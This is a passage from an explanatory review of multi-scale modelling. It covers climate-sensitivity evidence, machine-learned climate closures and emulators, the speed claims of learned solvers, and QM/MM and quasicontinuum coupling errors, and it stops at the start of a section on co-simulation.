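Wilson Kemsley and colleagues used satellite records to measure how clouds respond to conditions such as temperature and humidity, then applied these responses to the changes that models predict. Their cloud feedback is 0.64 ± 0.32, higher than the 0.45 ± 0.54 in the 2020 assessment. Although the new value is more certain, using it in the assessment's Bayesian calculation slightly widened the range of climate sensitivities, because the range widens as λ approaches zero. Other statistical methods and sets of models gave central sensitivities as high as 4.9 °C from the same cloud measurements. The team also found that several models had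 about the right total feedback from high clouds because their errors in the separate effects on sunlight and outgoing heat offset each other.

In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) lower the upper end of the range of climate sensitivity. Recent reconstructions suggest that the Pliocene, about three million years ago, was 4 °C warmer than preindustrial times with carbon dioxide near today's level, which would imply a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. Using five atmospheric models, they found that differences in ice sheets, vegetation and land surface had warmed the Southern Ocean and North Atlantic especially strongly and reduced low cloud there. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't have this effect, so they corrected the estimate for it. The correction relies on the models' cloud schemes, although it had the same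 direction in all five.

Satellite measurements since 2001 are evidence against the lowest values of climate sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, separated the trends in absorbed sunlight and escaping heat. Models with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less could not match the observations. A central estimate of 2.8 °C falls within that range, though the uncertainties overlap. Absorbed sunlight also rose faster per degree of warming in the satellite record than in any CMIP6 model. The models' range is therefore not a sound bound, just as the spread between aircraft codes was not.

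Low clouds may not be the reason. Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, found that changes in low cloud added 0.22 watts per square metre per decade, which is within the range that models simulate. That range is wide, however, from about zero to 0.36 within one standard deviation, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) estimates that observations could determine climate sensitivity by the end of the century if it is low, but that even 80 more years of data would not be enough if it is high.

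### Simulating the storms instead

Superparameterization replaces the convection scheme with a small cloud model in every grid cell. Wojciech Grabowski and Piotr Smolarkiewicz proposed it in 1999, and it works much like the heterogeneous multiscale method. The large model passes its winds, temperature and humidity to the small one, which simulates the clouds and returns the average heating and moistening. To save computing, the small model is usually a vertical slice, for example 32 columns spaced 4 kilometres apart. Covering a square 128 kilometres on each side at the same spacing would take 1,024 columns.

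Even so, the method typically multiplies the computing by a hundred or more. It better simulates the daily timing of rain and the large rain systems that travel along the equator. But storms can't pass from one cell's cloud model to the next, early versions produced too much rain over the western Pacific in summer, and columns this wide still don't resolve low clouds.

The other approach is to refine the global grid. The nextGEMS project simulated the years 2020 to 2049 with two models, ICON and IFS-FESOM, using an atmospheric grid of about 10 kilometres and an ocean grid of 5 kilometres. ICON has no convection scheme. IFS-FESOM kept one, but *nextGEMS pre-final*, from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ), notes that the team cut the mass flux at cloud base by a factor of six. For each day of computing, ICON simulated 414 days on 18% of the centre's supercomputer and IFS-FESOM simulated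 600 days on 9%, so each model took less than a month to simulate the 30 years.

ICON and IFS-FESOM both place tropical rain over land well, and ICON reproduces the yearly cycle of low cloud off California. Both do worse in the western Pacific. ICON produces two bands of rain there, as many coarse models do, and its rainfall at the equator is 7 millimetres a day too low, compared with 3 for IFS-FESOM. ICON is also about 1 °C too cold globally in its first four years. Segura and colleagues conclude that a 10-kilometre grid is too coarse for the western Pacific, and that both teams have to correct the rain there by tuning, one through its convection scheme and the other through turbulence and microphysics.

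These models are already becoming a basis for decisions. NextGEMS laid the foundation for the climate model of Destination Earth, a European Union initiative meant to help governments plan for local effects of warming. According to DKRZ, that model also benefits from NextGEMS's tuning of the radiation balance.

Computing time rises steeply as the grid gets finer. In ICON, halving the spacing from 10 to 5 kilometres made the model run seven times slower. If two more halvings each slowed it by the same factor, simulating 30 years at 1.25 kilometres would occupy the entire supercomputer for about four and a half years, and the grid would still be too coarse to resolve deep convection adequately.

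## Can machine learning supply the missing small-scale physics?

The closures in the last two sections are formulas that people devised, with a few fitted numbers. A machine-learned closure is a neural network, often with millions of adjustable numbers, fitted to measurements or to a finer simulation. Neural networks have three main uses in multi-scale modelling. A closure supplies only the missing term in a conventional solver, such as the heating by clouds in a grid cell. A surrogate replaces one whole component, such as the electron-level calculation of the forces between atoms. An emulator replaces the entire model and computes, for example, the next state of the atmosphere directly from the present one. Emulators save the most computing, while closures keep the most established physics.

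### How a network with a perfect score can crash a simulation

Developers usually train and test a closure offline, by giving it recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded answers. They keep some records out of training for the test. When the closure runs online, inside the solver, each output changes the state of the simulation, which supplies the next input. Small errors can therefore push the simulation into states that are not in the records.

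Suppose x and y are the temperature anomalies of two neighbouring layers of air, and each layer really loses a tenth of its anomaly per time step. In all the training data, the two layers happen to be equally warm. A network might then learn

change in x = 0.2x − 0.3y

change in y = 0.2y − 0.3x.

Whenever x = y, both formulas give the correct answer, −0.1x, so the network gets a perfect score on held-out data of the same kind. In a coupled run, rounding or some other part of the model soon makes the layers differ slightly. At every step, the network multiplies this difference by 1.5, although in reality it would shrink by a tenth. A difference of a millionth of a degree grows to more than one degree after 35 steps.

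Real closures have hundreds of inputs, many of them closely correlated, so a good test score leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published network meant to learn an equation's Green's function, the response to a source at a single point. Its test error was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the function it learned was asymmetric and violated the boundary condition.

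### Keeping the coupled run stable

One remedy is to train through the solver, which means running the network and the solver together for many steps and scoring the final state. In the example, a difference of a thousandth of a degree grows to only 0.0015 degrees after one step, which barely affects the score, but to 3.3 degrees after 20 steps. Training this way requires calculating how the final error depends on every number in the network, through every step of the solver, so developers often have to rewrite the solver. The simulations used in training also cover short periods compared with a climate simulation. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) gives periods of six hours to five days for NeuralGCM, a climate model discussed below.

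Another is to add small random errors to the training inputs while keeping the correct next state as the target. In the example, the best fit then sets the next value of each layer to 0.45(x + y), which removes any difference between the layers in a single step. The run is now stable but still inaccurate, because differences should fade by only 10% per step.

Developers can also build physical laws into the network. For example, a closure that outputs flows between layers cannot create energy, because whatever leaves one layer enters the next. This rules out some errors but doesn't guarantee stability. In the example above, the total x + y is exact at every step while the difference grows without bound.

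Building physical laws into a learned model greatly reduced its errors in *Data-Driven Particle Dynamics* (Hernández, Win and colleagues, 2025). The coarse particle model conserves momentum, obeys the first and second laws of thermodynamics, and matches its random forces to its friction. It was trained on a gas stirred into vortices, then tested on the same gas at rest and in a shearing flow. Its errors in predicting how long particles keep their velocities were 4% and 8%, respectively. A conventional particle model with four fitted parameters had errors of 45% and 22%, and an ordinary neural network was wrong by factors of more than 10,000. However, the ordinary network failed just as badly on the vortex flow it had trained on, so the comparison is better evidence that built-in laws keep a model stable than that they help it extrapolate. In two polymer tests, the constrained model ran about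 4 and 12 times as fast as the full simulation.

A gas like this is much simpler than the turbulence around a wing. Learned turbulence closures are typically trained on direct simulations, which are feasible only at Reynolds numbers far below an airliner's, so aircraft designers would always be extrapolating. A correction that improves predictions for one separated flow can also worsen them for the simple attached flows to which the original constants were fitted.

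The crudest remedy is a limiter, which clips any output that falls outside a permitted range. One version of NeuralGCM, for example, adjusts its predicted evaporation whenever its water budget would imply negative rainfall. Users of NeuralGCM also hold the planet's average surface pressure fixed to keep long runs stable. A limiter can hide a fault in the network, and it may break a conservation law unless something else compensates.

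Choosing inputs that change little with warming can reduce the need for extrapolation. Saturated air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so 4 °C of warming raises absolute humidity by roughly 30%, while relative humidity changes little. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) therefore tries relative humidity as an input instead of absolute humidity. *CERA* (2025) tests a learned closure for moist air at 4 °C of warming, but suggests that such methods may in practice be used for modest warming over the next few decades.

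### The ClimSim competition

ClimSim is a public dataset for training networks to replace the small cloud models used in superparameterization. In the version used for the competition, the global model has 384 coarse columns, and the dataset contains the inputs and outputs of each column's cloud model every 20 minutes. Seven simulated years yield about 70 million training examples. *ClimSim-Online* (2023) adds software for running a trained network inside the climate model.

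In 2024, about 700 teams competed for $50,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. They were ranked on offline accuracy alone. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) then tested five of the winning designs online, along with an established network called U-Net. They trained each of the six designs in five ways, using three random starting points for each, and ran the resulting 90 networks in the climate model for up to five simulated years.

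| Training method | What happened in the climate model |
|---|---|
| Standard | Five designs ran without drift; ConvNeXt developed large temperature errors |
| Network also predicts its own error | One run crashed in the fourth year and another had persistently large temperature errors |
| Extra penalty for errors in vertical differences | One run crashed in the fifth year |
| Inputs scaled in three ways at once | Every run of three designs drifted badly or crashed, as did one run of a fourth |
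| More inputs, including latitude and recent rates of change | The contest's winning design crashed within ten days; only one of three runs of another finished |

Adding inputs made every design more accurate offline. Online, it made the winning design crash but moved ConvNeXt from worst to best for temperature. Networks that differed only in their random starting point also behaved differently, so developers have to test the particular network they intend to use.

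Lin and colleagues still regard the results as a milestone, because several designs ran stably with realistic cloud physics, which had been difficult before. Their best runs reduced the previous record errors by 8 to 20%, depending on the variable, though no single run was best on every variable. All the designs produced too little water vapour in the tropics and underestimated extreme rain in the standard setup. Because they shared these errors, agreement between networks is weak evidence of accuracy, as it was between aircraft codes. ClimSim contains only one climate, close to today's, so these tests cannot show how the closures would respond to warming.

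### Learned models in a warmer climate

NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, joins a conventional solver for large-scale air motion to a neural network that supplies everything else. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that learned rainfall directly from satellite observations. The paper reports more realistic extremes and daily timing of rain than in conventional climate models, even though the model's grid cells are 2.8 degrees wide.

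Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* that the original NeuralGCM responded plausibly when the sea surface was 1 or 2 °C warmer, but departed from physical expectations at 4 °C. They repeated the test with the rainfall version, running three 36-year simulations at each level of warming. With the sea 4 °C warmer, air near the surface warmed by 3.0 °C on average, compared with 4.2 °C in conventional models. They expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM has no land feedbacks. Rainfall increased by 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4% in conventional models.

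These global averages are fairly close, but the circulation is less convincing. The southern jet stream moved towards the equator, whereas it moves towards the pole in conventional models. The tropical lower stratosphere cooled too much. Chen and colleagues think NeuralGCM learned this cooling from the historical record, in which the sea warmed while changes in carbon dioxide and ozone cooled the stratosphere. Neither gas was an input, so the network would have associated the cooling with the warmer sea.

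*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of eight models from six groups, including emulators with no conventional solver. The groups trained their models on ERA5 up to 2014 and ran them to 2024 with observed sea temperatures. Most had smaller average errors than a conventional climate model, although that model was never tuned to ERA5. Several underestimated recent warming. When the organisers raised sea temperatures by 2 and 4 °C, three models simulated cooler land. A finer-grid version of NeuralGCM and a pure emulator called DLESyM came fairly close to the conventional model. But DLESyM fills in artificial sea temperatures over land, and the test raised these too, which may have helped it.

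The organisers excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because a network can infer the date from the gas's steady rise and memorise when particular events happened. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) finds signs of a similar shortcut in ACE, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI. Versions that received carbon dioxide seemed to rely on its rise more than on sea temperature, and a version without it failed to learn the historical warming trend.

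In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) traced ACE's failures to the same correlation. One earlier version cooled the land when the sea warmed. Another, when carbon dioxide was suddenly quadrupled, jumped almost at once to a climate that should have taken years to develop, without the energy needed for the change. The team ran new training simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days, between a quarter and four times a central value. They also trained the emulator over as many as 20 steps and added an energy constraint. The new emulator handled both tests, with about 25% fewer training samples than either predecessor.

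This success depends on a physics-based model that can simulate the missing combinations. The emulator was trained on output from a conventional model with a grid of about 100 kilometres and, as Clark and colleagues note, inherits its biases. It can simulate that model's response to carbon dioxide at roughly 775 years per day on one graphics processor, but it can't reduce the uncertainty in the model's cloud scheme. NeuralGCM is trained on a reconstruction of real weather and could in principle improve on such schemes, but there are no observations of a world 4 °C warmer to check it against.

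### Formulas for the forces between atoms

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are the surrogates that chemists use most. The network usually predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms from the distances and angles between neighbouring atoms, so rotating the whole arrangement does not change the predicted energy. The program calculates the forces from the slope of the energy, which ensures that they conserve energy. A potential can satisfy rotational symmetry and energy conservation exactly and still predict the wrong energy for an arrangement unlike its training data.

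General-purpose potentials are designed to cover most chemical elements with a single network. Much of their early training data came from crystals with atoms at or near their resting positions. As atoms move away from these positions, the predicted energy tends to rise too slowly, an error called softening. An atom hopping to an empty site passes through an arrangement that is poorly represented in that data, and the hopping rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier. In a simulation of reactor steel at 300 °C, underestimating a 1-electronvolt barrier by 10% would make hops about 7.6 times too frequent, and damage would build up at the wrong rate.

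Newer training sets include distorted and high-temperature arrangements of atoms. A few extra electron-level calculations for the material being studied can also often correct much of the softening. Many chemists also train several potentials and run a new electron-level calculation wherever they disagree, which catches many errors but not those that all the potentials share.

### How much faster are learned solvers?

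Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined claims that learned solvers are faster for equations related to fluid flow. They found 82 articles that compared a learned solver with a conventional one, and 76 of them claimed the learned solver was better. They argue that a fair comparison must use an efficient conventional method and match the two solvers in accuracy or running time. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules, 2 were doubtful cases and 14 were fair.

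They also repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger conventional methods, which beat the learned solver in seven cases. The table gives five of the ten.

| Problem | Published result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, most cited article | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
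| Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| A substance carried by a steady current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Negative results were also rare. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence, though not proof, that researchers underreport failures. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather, climate, multi-scale modelling and the turbulence closures discussed in the earlier section, so the 79% figure doesn't apply to ClimSim or NeuralGCM.

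Later work has mostly extended the criticism. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) repeats the finding and warns against comparing a network built for one narrow problem with general-purpose software. Huang and colleagues calculate how often someone must use a surrogate before it saves any computing:

N = (n·c + T) / (q − s).

Here n is the number of training solutions, and the other symbols measure computation: c for each training solution, T for training, q for an equally accurate conventional solution and s for one use of the surrogate. If c is at least as large as q, the number of uses needed to break even, N, is always greater than n. In tests on flow through porous rock with a popular network, the Fourier neural operator, a surrogate trained on 1,000 solutions broke even after about 30,000 uses on a 64 by 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. In the network's original showcase application,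 including this computation reduced a 440-fold speed-up to about 1.5-fold.

Clark and colleagues describe climate emulators as about 100 times faster than conventional models. But their emulator has 8 vertical layers, while the model it imitates has 79, so a coarser conventional model might also achieve some of that speedup.

### What anyone can guarantee

Nearly all the results above are average test errors, which do not limit how large any single error can be. For a closure, even the average may be misleading unless the test was online, with the closure running inside the simulation.

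Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for any network. The user takes n test cases that played no part in training, sorts the errors by size, and uses the k-th smallest as an error bar, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The next error falls within the bar with probability at least 1 − α if the new case comes from the same source as the test cases. With 999 cases and α = 1%, the bar is the 990th smallest error. The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so the 1% of cases with errors outside the bar could all occur in severe storms.

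Coupling violates the condition, because the network's errors change its later inputs. Even if coverage stayed at 99%, a closure that acts every 20 minutes could miss about 260 times a year in each column. A user could instead treat each complete coupled run as one case, but a 99% guarantee would then need at least 99 comparable runs with known outcomes. That is feasible when the aim is to imitate another simulator, but not when it is to predict the real climate of 2100, for which there are no observations yet.

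Soundness requires a worst-case bound, which covers every permitted input. Such bounds exist for some surrogates of known equations. For steady heat flow, a program can insert the approximate solution into the equation and measure how far the two sides differ. Dividing this mismatch by a stability constant gives a guaranteed limit on the error. Certified reduced basis methods use this principle, and they calculate both the answer and its bound quickly because they combine a small number of precomputed solutions. Huang and colleagues recommend them when the equation depends on its parameters in a simple way, but the dependence in their porous-rock problem was too complicated for a certified method with fast evaluation.

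A limiter can provide a weaker kind of bound for a learned closure. Suppose it keeps the network's heating within 0.01 °C per 20-minute step of a conventional cloud scheme's. If the rest of the model shrinks differences by 1% per step, simulations using the two schemes can never be more than 1 °C apart, but if it magnifies them by 1% per step, the bound reaches 35 °C after five days. The atmosphere is chaotic and magnifies differences, so this method cannot usefully bound a long climate run. Even the 1 °C bound would limit only the distance from the conventional scheme's simulation, whose own error is unknown.

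## Where do errors enter when an atomic model is joined to a coarser one?

The closures in earlier sections summarise small processes for a coarse model that covers the whole system. Modellers can also divide the system in space, running a fine model where detail matters and a coarse one elsewhere, while the two exchange forces. An article from Psi-k, a network of researchers who simulate materials from the behaviour of their electrons, gives brittle fracture as the standard case. The load on the whole object breaks bonds at the crack tip, and the growing crack changes how the object carries the load, so modellers can't finish one level before starting the other. The errors typical of this approach arise at the interface, where atoms have neighbours that follow a different model.

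### A quantum region inside a classical molecule

In 1976, Arieh Warshel and Michael Levitt published a method for simulating enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Modelling how a chemical bond breaks requires quantum mechanics, but a reaction involves only a few of an enzyme's thousands of atoms. Their method, now called QM/MM, applies quantum mechanics (QM) to those few atoms and molecular mechanics (MM) to the rest. Molecular mechanics gives each atom a fixed charge and treats bonds as springs.

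Chemists write the total energy in one of two ways. The additive formula is

E = E_QM(inner) + E_MM(outer) + E_coupling,

where the last term covers the electrical forces between the two regions, the short-range forces between their atoms, and any bonds that cross the boundary. The subtractive formula is

E = E_MM(whole) + E_QM(inner) − E_MM(inner).

The subtractive scheme for joining quantum and classical models calculates the energy of the whole system classically, then replaces the classical energy of the inner region with its quantum energy. This avoids a separate coupling formula, but the modeller needs classical parameters for the reacting atoms, and errors in those parameters still affect the forces between the regions.

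In the simplest subtractive version, the surroundings push on the inner atoms but cannot shift their electrons. Most enzyme studies therefore include the classical charges in the quantum calculation. If classical atom M has charge q_M and position R_M, and the inner region has nuclei of charge Z_A at positions R_A and an electron density n(r), the extra energy in atomic units is

Σ_M q_M [Σ_A Z_A/|R_A − R_M| − ∫ n(r)/|r − R_M| dr].

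The inner electrons can now respond to the charges outside, although those charges usually stay fixed.

The boundary often cuts through a bond, which leaves the quantum region with an unpaired electron that the real molecule doesn't have. Modellers usually repair this by adding a link atom, an artificial hydrogen, on the cut bond. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.53 ångströms long (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres) and one between carbon and hydrogen is about 1.09, so the link atom sits 0.44 ångströms from the classical carbon it replaces. At that distance, the electric potential from the carbon's charge is about 3.5 times its value at the other end of the real bond. A positive charge there can pull the quantum electrons out of place, because a classical atom has no electrons to repel them. To prevent this, modellers delete the charge, move it to neighbouring atoms or spread it into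 a cloud, but each remedy also changes the electric field in which the reaction takes place.

### How large the quantum region has to be

Kulik, Zhang and colleagues studied catechol O-methyltransferase, an enzyme that regulates dopamine and similar substances by attaching a methyl group to them, in *How Large Should the QM Region Be in QM/MM Calculations* (2015). They repeated the same calculation ten times, each with a different quantum region. The smallest region contained only the reactants and a magnesium ion, 64 atoms, and the largest had 940 atoms, almost a third of the protein. Typical studies had used quantum regions of tens of atoms.

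The energy barrier to the reaction fell from 24 to 16 kilocalories per mole as the region grew, and it settled only at about 500 to 600 atoms. At 300 kelvin, lowering a barrier by 8 kilocalories per mole makes a reaction nearly 700,000 times faster. The overall energy of the reaction also shifted by about 20 kilocalories per mole, so that the reaction appeared to absorb energy with the smallest region but released 11 or 12 kilocalories per mole with large ones. Experiments imply a barrier of 18 kilocalories per mole, but that figure includes entropy, which the calculation left out. Kulik and colleagues expect the energy barrier alone to be slightly lower.

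The errors arose mainly because electrons cannot cross the boundary, not because bonds were cut there. The smallest region cuts no bonds and gave the worst results, while the largest cuts 28. The total charge of the smallest region is fixed at +2, although the charge of the real reactants is not conserved. In larger regions, electrons flow in from the surrounding protein. The charge on the catechol then changes from about −0.25 to −0.75, which draws the reactants together and lowers the barrier. Kulik and colleagues doubt that more elaborate classical models, in which the charges respond to the electric field, would help much.

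Results that stop changing as the quantum region grows are weaker evidence than an error bound. Even the largest calculation treated two-thirds of the protein classically. The starting structure also affected the results. Using the measured crystal structure instead of a simulated one shortened the distance between the reacting atoms from 2.85 to as little as 2.65 ångströms, while enlarging the region changed it by about 0.3 ångströms. A larger region can also expose faults in the quantum method. With B3LYP, a widely used version of density functional theory, the gap between filled and empty electron levels wrongly closed once the region reached 268 atoms, so Kulik and colleagues had to use a different version.

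A smaller region is enough if it contains the right atoms. To find them, Kulik and colleagues removed the reactants from the 940-atom calculation and recorded which residues' charges changed (residues are the building blocks of the protein). A region with the 16 most affected residues had only 296 atoms but reproduced the charges from the full calculation almost exactly. A region of similar size chosen by distance was much less accurate. A chemist would probably not have picked some of the 16, and a residue that helps prepare the catechol for the reaction turned out to be unnecessary. However, the team needed the large calculation to find out which residues mattered.

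Chemists can make large regions practical to simulate by replacing the quantum calculation with a machine-learned potential. The standard kind takes only the positions of the inner atoms as inputs, so the charges outside cannot affect it unless its developers add them to the inputs and the training data. If the training calculations used too small a region, the potential will reproduce the resulting error. The Learn on the Fly scheme avoids training in advance. It calculates quantum forces at intervals, adjusts a classical potential to match them, and uses that potential for the steps in between. libAtoms' *Step 3*, a software tutorial, applies the scheme to a crack in silicon.

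### Ghost forces in a perfect crystal

Ellad Tadmor, Michael Ortiz and Rob Phillips introduced the quasicontinuum method in 1996 for simulating defects in crystals. Near the defect, the program follows every atom. Elsewhere, it follows only the atoms at the corners of a mesh and assumes the crystal between them stretches evenly. It calculates the energy of each piece of mesh by applying the same atomic force law to a perfect crystal with that stretch, a method called the Cauchy-Born rule. For an evenly stretched crystal, the atomic, continuum and joined models therefore have exactly the same energy. The forces at the interface can still be wrong, even in a simple chain of atoms.

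Suppose the atoms of a chain are a distance a apart, and each has bonds to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours on both sides. A bond of length r has energy φ(r). Atoms up to number K belong to the atomic region, and those from K + 1 onwards to the continuum. If y_j is the position of atom j, an atom in the atomic region contributes half the energy of each of its second-neighbour bonds:

½φ(y_{j+2} − y_j) + ½φ(y_j − y_{j−2}).

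A continuum atom has to assume even stretching, so it uses twice the adjacent gap instead:

½φ(2(y_{j+1} − y_j)) + ½φ(2(y_j − y_{j−1})).

Let T = φ′(2a) be the tension in a second-neighbour bond. It is generally not zero even in an unloaded crystal, where a slight compression of the nearest-neighbour bonds balances it. Atom K − 1 has second-neighbour bonds to K − 3 and K + 1. Both halves of the first bond are present, so it pulls left with force T. The second bond has only the half that belongs to atom K − 1, because K + 1 uses the continuum formula, so it pulls right with only T/2. Differentiating the energy gives the pulls on the other atoms in the same way. (The nearest-neighbour bonds cancel throughout.)

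| Atom | Pull to the left | Pull to the right | Unbalanced force |
|---|---|---|---|
| K − 1 | T | T/2 | T/2 to the left |
| K | T | 3T/2 | T/2 to the right |
| K + 1 | 3T/2 | 2T | T/2 to the right |
| K + 2 | 5T/2 | 2T | T/2 to the left |

These four atoms should have no net force on them, like all the others. Researchers call the unbalanced forces ghost forces. They widen the gap between atoms K − 1 and K and narrow the gap between K + 1 and K + 2. For the Lennard-Jones formula, φ(r) = 1/r¹² − 2/r⁶, each of these gaps changes by about 0.06%. The change is larger in materials with stronger second-neighbour forces.

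In *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*, Dobson and Luskin (2008) proved that, for small displacements, the error in the atoms' positions is of order h, where h is the atomic spacing as a fraction of the chain's length. This error therefore vanishes as h approaches zero. The error in the local stretch does not shrink at the interface, but it falls to order h within a distance of order h on the continuum side and h|log h| on the atomic side. In a chain of a million atoms, the second distance is about 14 spacings, times a constant. Similarly, the layered wall's overall temperature profile converged although the gradient within the layers did not. An engineer who wants the shape of the whole specimen can ignore such an error, but it could matter for a defect that moves close to the interface.

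The disturbed strip is much wider in two dimensions. For a flat interface, its width is of order √h, according to *On the effect of ghost force in the quasicontinuum method* (2012), or on the order of a thousand spacings with a million atoms along each side. *Ghost Force Influence of a Quasicontinuum Method in Two Dimension* (2012) proves that the error in position is still only of order h.

When the atoms move, ghost forces make the error oscillate rapidly. In the one-dimensional case studied in the first of these papers, the amplitude is again of order h. The paper distinguishes this error from wave reflection, which also occurs at the interface. A mesh cannot carry waves shorter than twice its spacing, so short waves leaving the atomic region may reflect back into it and heat the defect.

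### Correct forces without an energy

Force-based coupling avoids ghost forces by not combining the two energies. The program calculates the force on each atom in the atomic region as if the whole crystal were atomic, and the force on each atom in the continuum region as if the whole crystal were continuum. In an evenly stretched crystal, both calculations correctly give zero force, so the joined model does too. *Iterative Methods for the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) calls this the only known quasicontinuum method that is consistent at every atom for a general atomic model. The method's main drawback is that no energy function produces these forces.

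The same chain shows why. Moving atom K + 2 changes the force on atom K, because K is in the atomic region and has a bond to K + 2. But moving K doesn't change the force on K + 2, because the continuum formula uses only the adjacent gaps. Suppose K + 2 moves right by a distance d, then K moves right by the same distance, then K + 2 moves back, and finally K moves back. Every atom is back where it started, yet the forces have done net work sd², where s = φ″(2a) is the stiffness of the second-neighbour bond. The opposite order gives −sd², so one of the two loops creates energy.

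A verifier can use conservation of energy to limit how fast any atom can move. If the total energy is constant and the potential energy has a known minimum, the kinetic energy can never exceed the difference between the two. Force-based coupling rules out this argument and the usual test of stability, which checks whether every small displacement raises the energy. *Sharp Stability Estimates for the Force-based Quasicontinuum Method* (2009) warns that a version of this test applied directly to the forces may be inappropriate.

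For a chain with second-neighbour bonds, the atomic model is stable if φ″(a) + 4φ″(2a) is positive. *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) proves that the force-based model is stable whenever φ″(a) + 8φ″(2a) is positive, which is a stricter condition because φ″(2a) is normally negative. The paper cites numerical evidence, but not a proof, that a weaker condition may be enough. It also says that some force-based QM/MM methods are likely to have similar stability problems.

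The choice of solver can also introduce errors. *A Computational and Theoretical Investigation of the Accuracy of Quasicontinuum Methods* (2010) reports that the nonlinear conjugate gradient method, a common way to find a crystal's resting state, can in theory give inaccurate results with these forces. Another solver, GMRES, was reliable in one-dimensional tests.

Some couplings have an energy and produce no ghost forces. *Consistent Energy-based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling for Two-body Potentials in Three Dimensions* (2011) develops one for materials whose energy is a sum over pairs of atoms. This coupling doesn't cover silicon, for example, because silicon's energy also depends on the angles between bonds.

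Ronald Miller and Ellad Tadmor compared the main coupling methods in *A unified framework and performance benchmark of fourteen multiscale atomistic/continuum coupling methods* (2009). They tested each method on a pair of dislocations in aluminium, the line defects whose movement lets a metal bend. They built all fourteen methods into one program, so differences in the results came from the methods rather than the programming. They linked particular design features to accuracy and speed, and released the program so that others could repeat the comparison.

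### Three levels around one crack

Abraham, Broughton and colleagues (1998), in *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation*, joined quantum, atomic and continuum models in a single simulation. It pulled a silicon slab with a small crack in the middle apart from both sides. Two outer regions used the finite element method, with 258,048 mesh points each. The region between them contained 1,032,192 classical atoms. For about 280 atoms at one tip of the crack, the simulation used tight binding, a fast and approximate quantum method. Eight processors took 1.5 seconds to update the forces on those 280 atoms, while 24 processors updated the million classical atoms in 1.8 seconds. Each quantum atom therefore needed about a thousand times as much computation as a classical one.

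The team handled each join differently. To join the continuum to the atoms, they shrank the mesh until its points coincided with atomic sites, then gave half weight to each model's description of the interactions that crossed the boundary. They closed the bonds cut between classical and quantum atoms with "silogens", artificial silicon atoms that form only one bond, like hydrogen. Silogens serve as link atoms, and the team designed them so that no charge would move when one occupied a normal lattice position.

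The joined model had a single total energy, which it conserved as long as the quantum region stayed in place, but the program moved that region every ten steps to follow the crack. Silicon also suited the half-weight rule. In the classical force law the team used, no bond in an unstrained crystal is under tension, so averaging produces no ghost forces at rest.

The slab failed when it had stretched by about 1.5%, and both ends of the crack soon reached 2,770 metres per second. Stress waves crossed from the atoms into the continuum without visible reflection. Only one end of the crack had a quantum region, but both ends advanced almost identically, which Abraham and colleagues took as evidence that the join between quantum and classical atoms was reliable. The result suggests that the join caused no large disturbance. But the two models give silicon nearly the same stiffness almost up to the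 point of failure, as the team acknowledged, so the test could not show how the join would perform where the models differ. It also gave no evidence that the quantum region made the crack's speed more accurate.

In *Handshaking Your Way to the Top* (2006), the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that the rules for joining the models in this kind of simulation come from none of the three theories. Continuum mechanics has no half-weighted cells, and quantum mechanics has no silicon atom that forms a single bond. Modellers devise such rules and keep them because the combined simulation works.

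Bursten (2018), in *Conceptual Strategies and Inter-Theory Relations*, objects that this treats two different kinds of joining as one, and traces each kind to the physics at its own scale. The silicon simulation supports this objection. Averaging is reasonable far from the crack because the two models give matching results for small strains there, whereas a silogen has to close a bond without moving charge, which is a quantum requirement. Physics therefore guided the choice of both rules but didn't fully determine either. A proof about the joined model would need an error bound for each rule as well as for each of the three models.

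## Can simulators that are each correct fail when they are connected?

The models in the silicon simulation ran together as parts of one calculation. Engineers more often connect programs that different teams wrote, such as a fluid solver and a structural solver. This is called co-simulation, or partitioned coupling when the programs divide up a single physical problem. Each program runs on its own and exchanges data with the others at set times. Between exchanges it uses assumed inputs, usually the last values it received. Even if each program solves its own equations exactly, these assumed inputs cause an error, which in some systems grows until the results are useless.

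### False energy from late data

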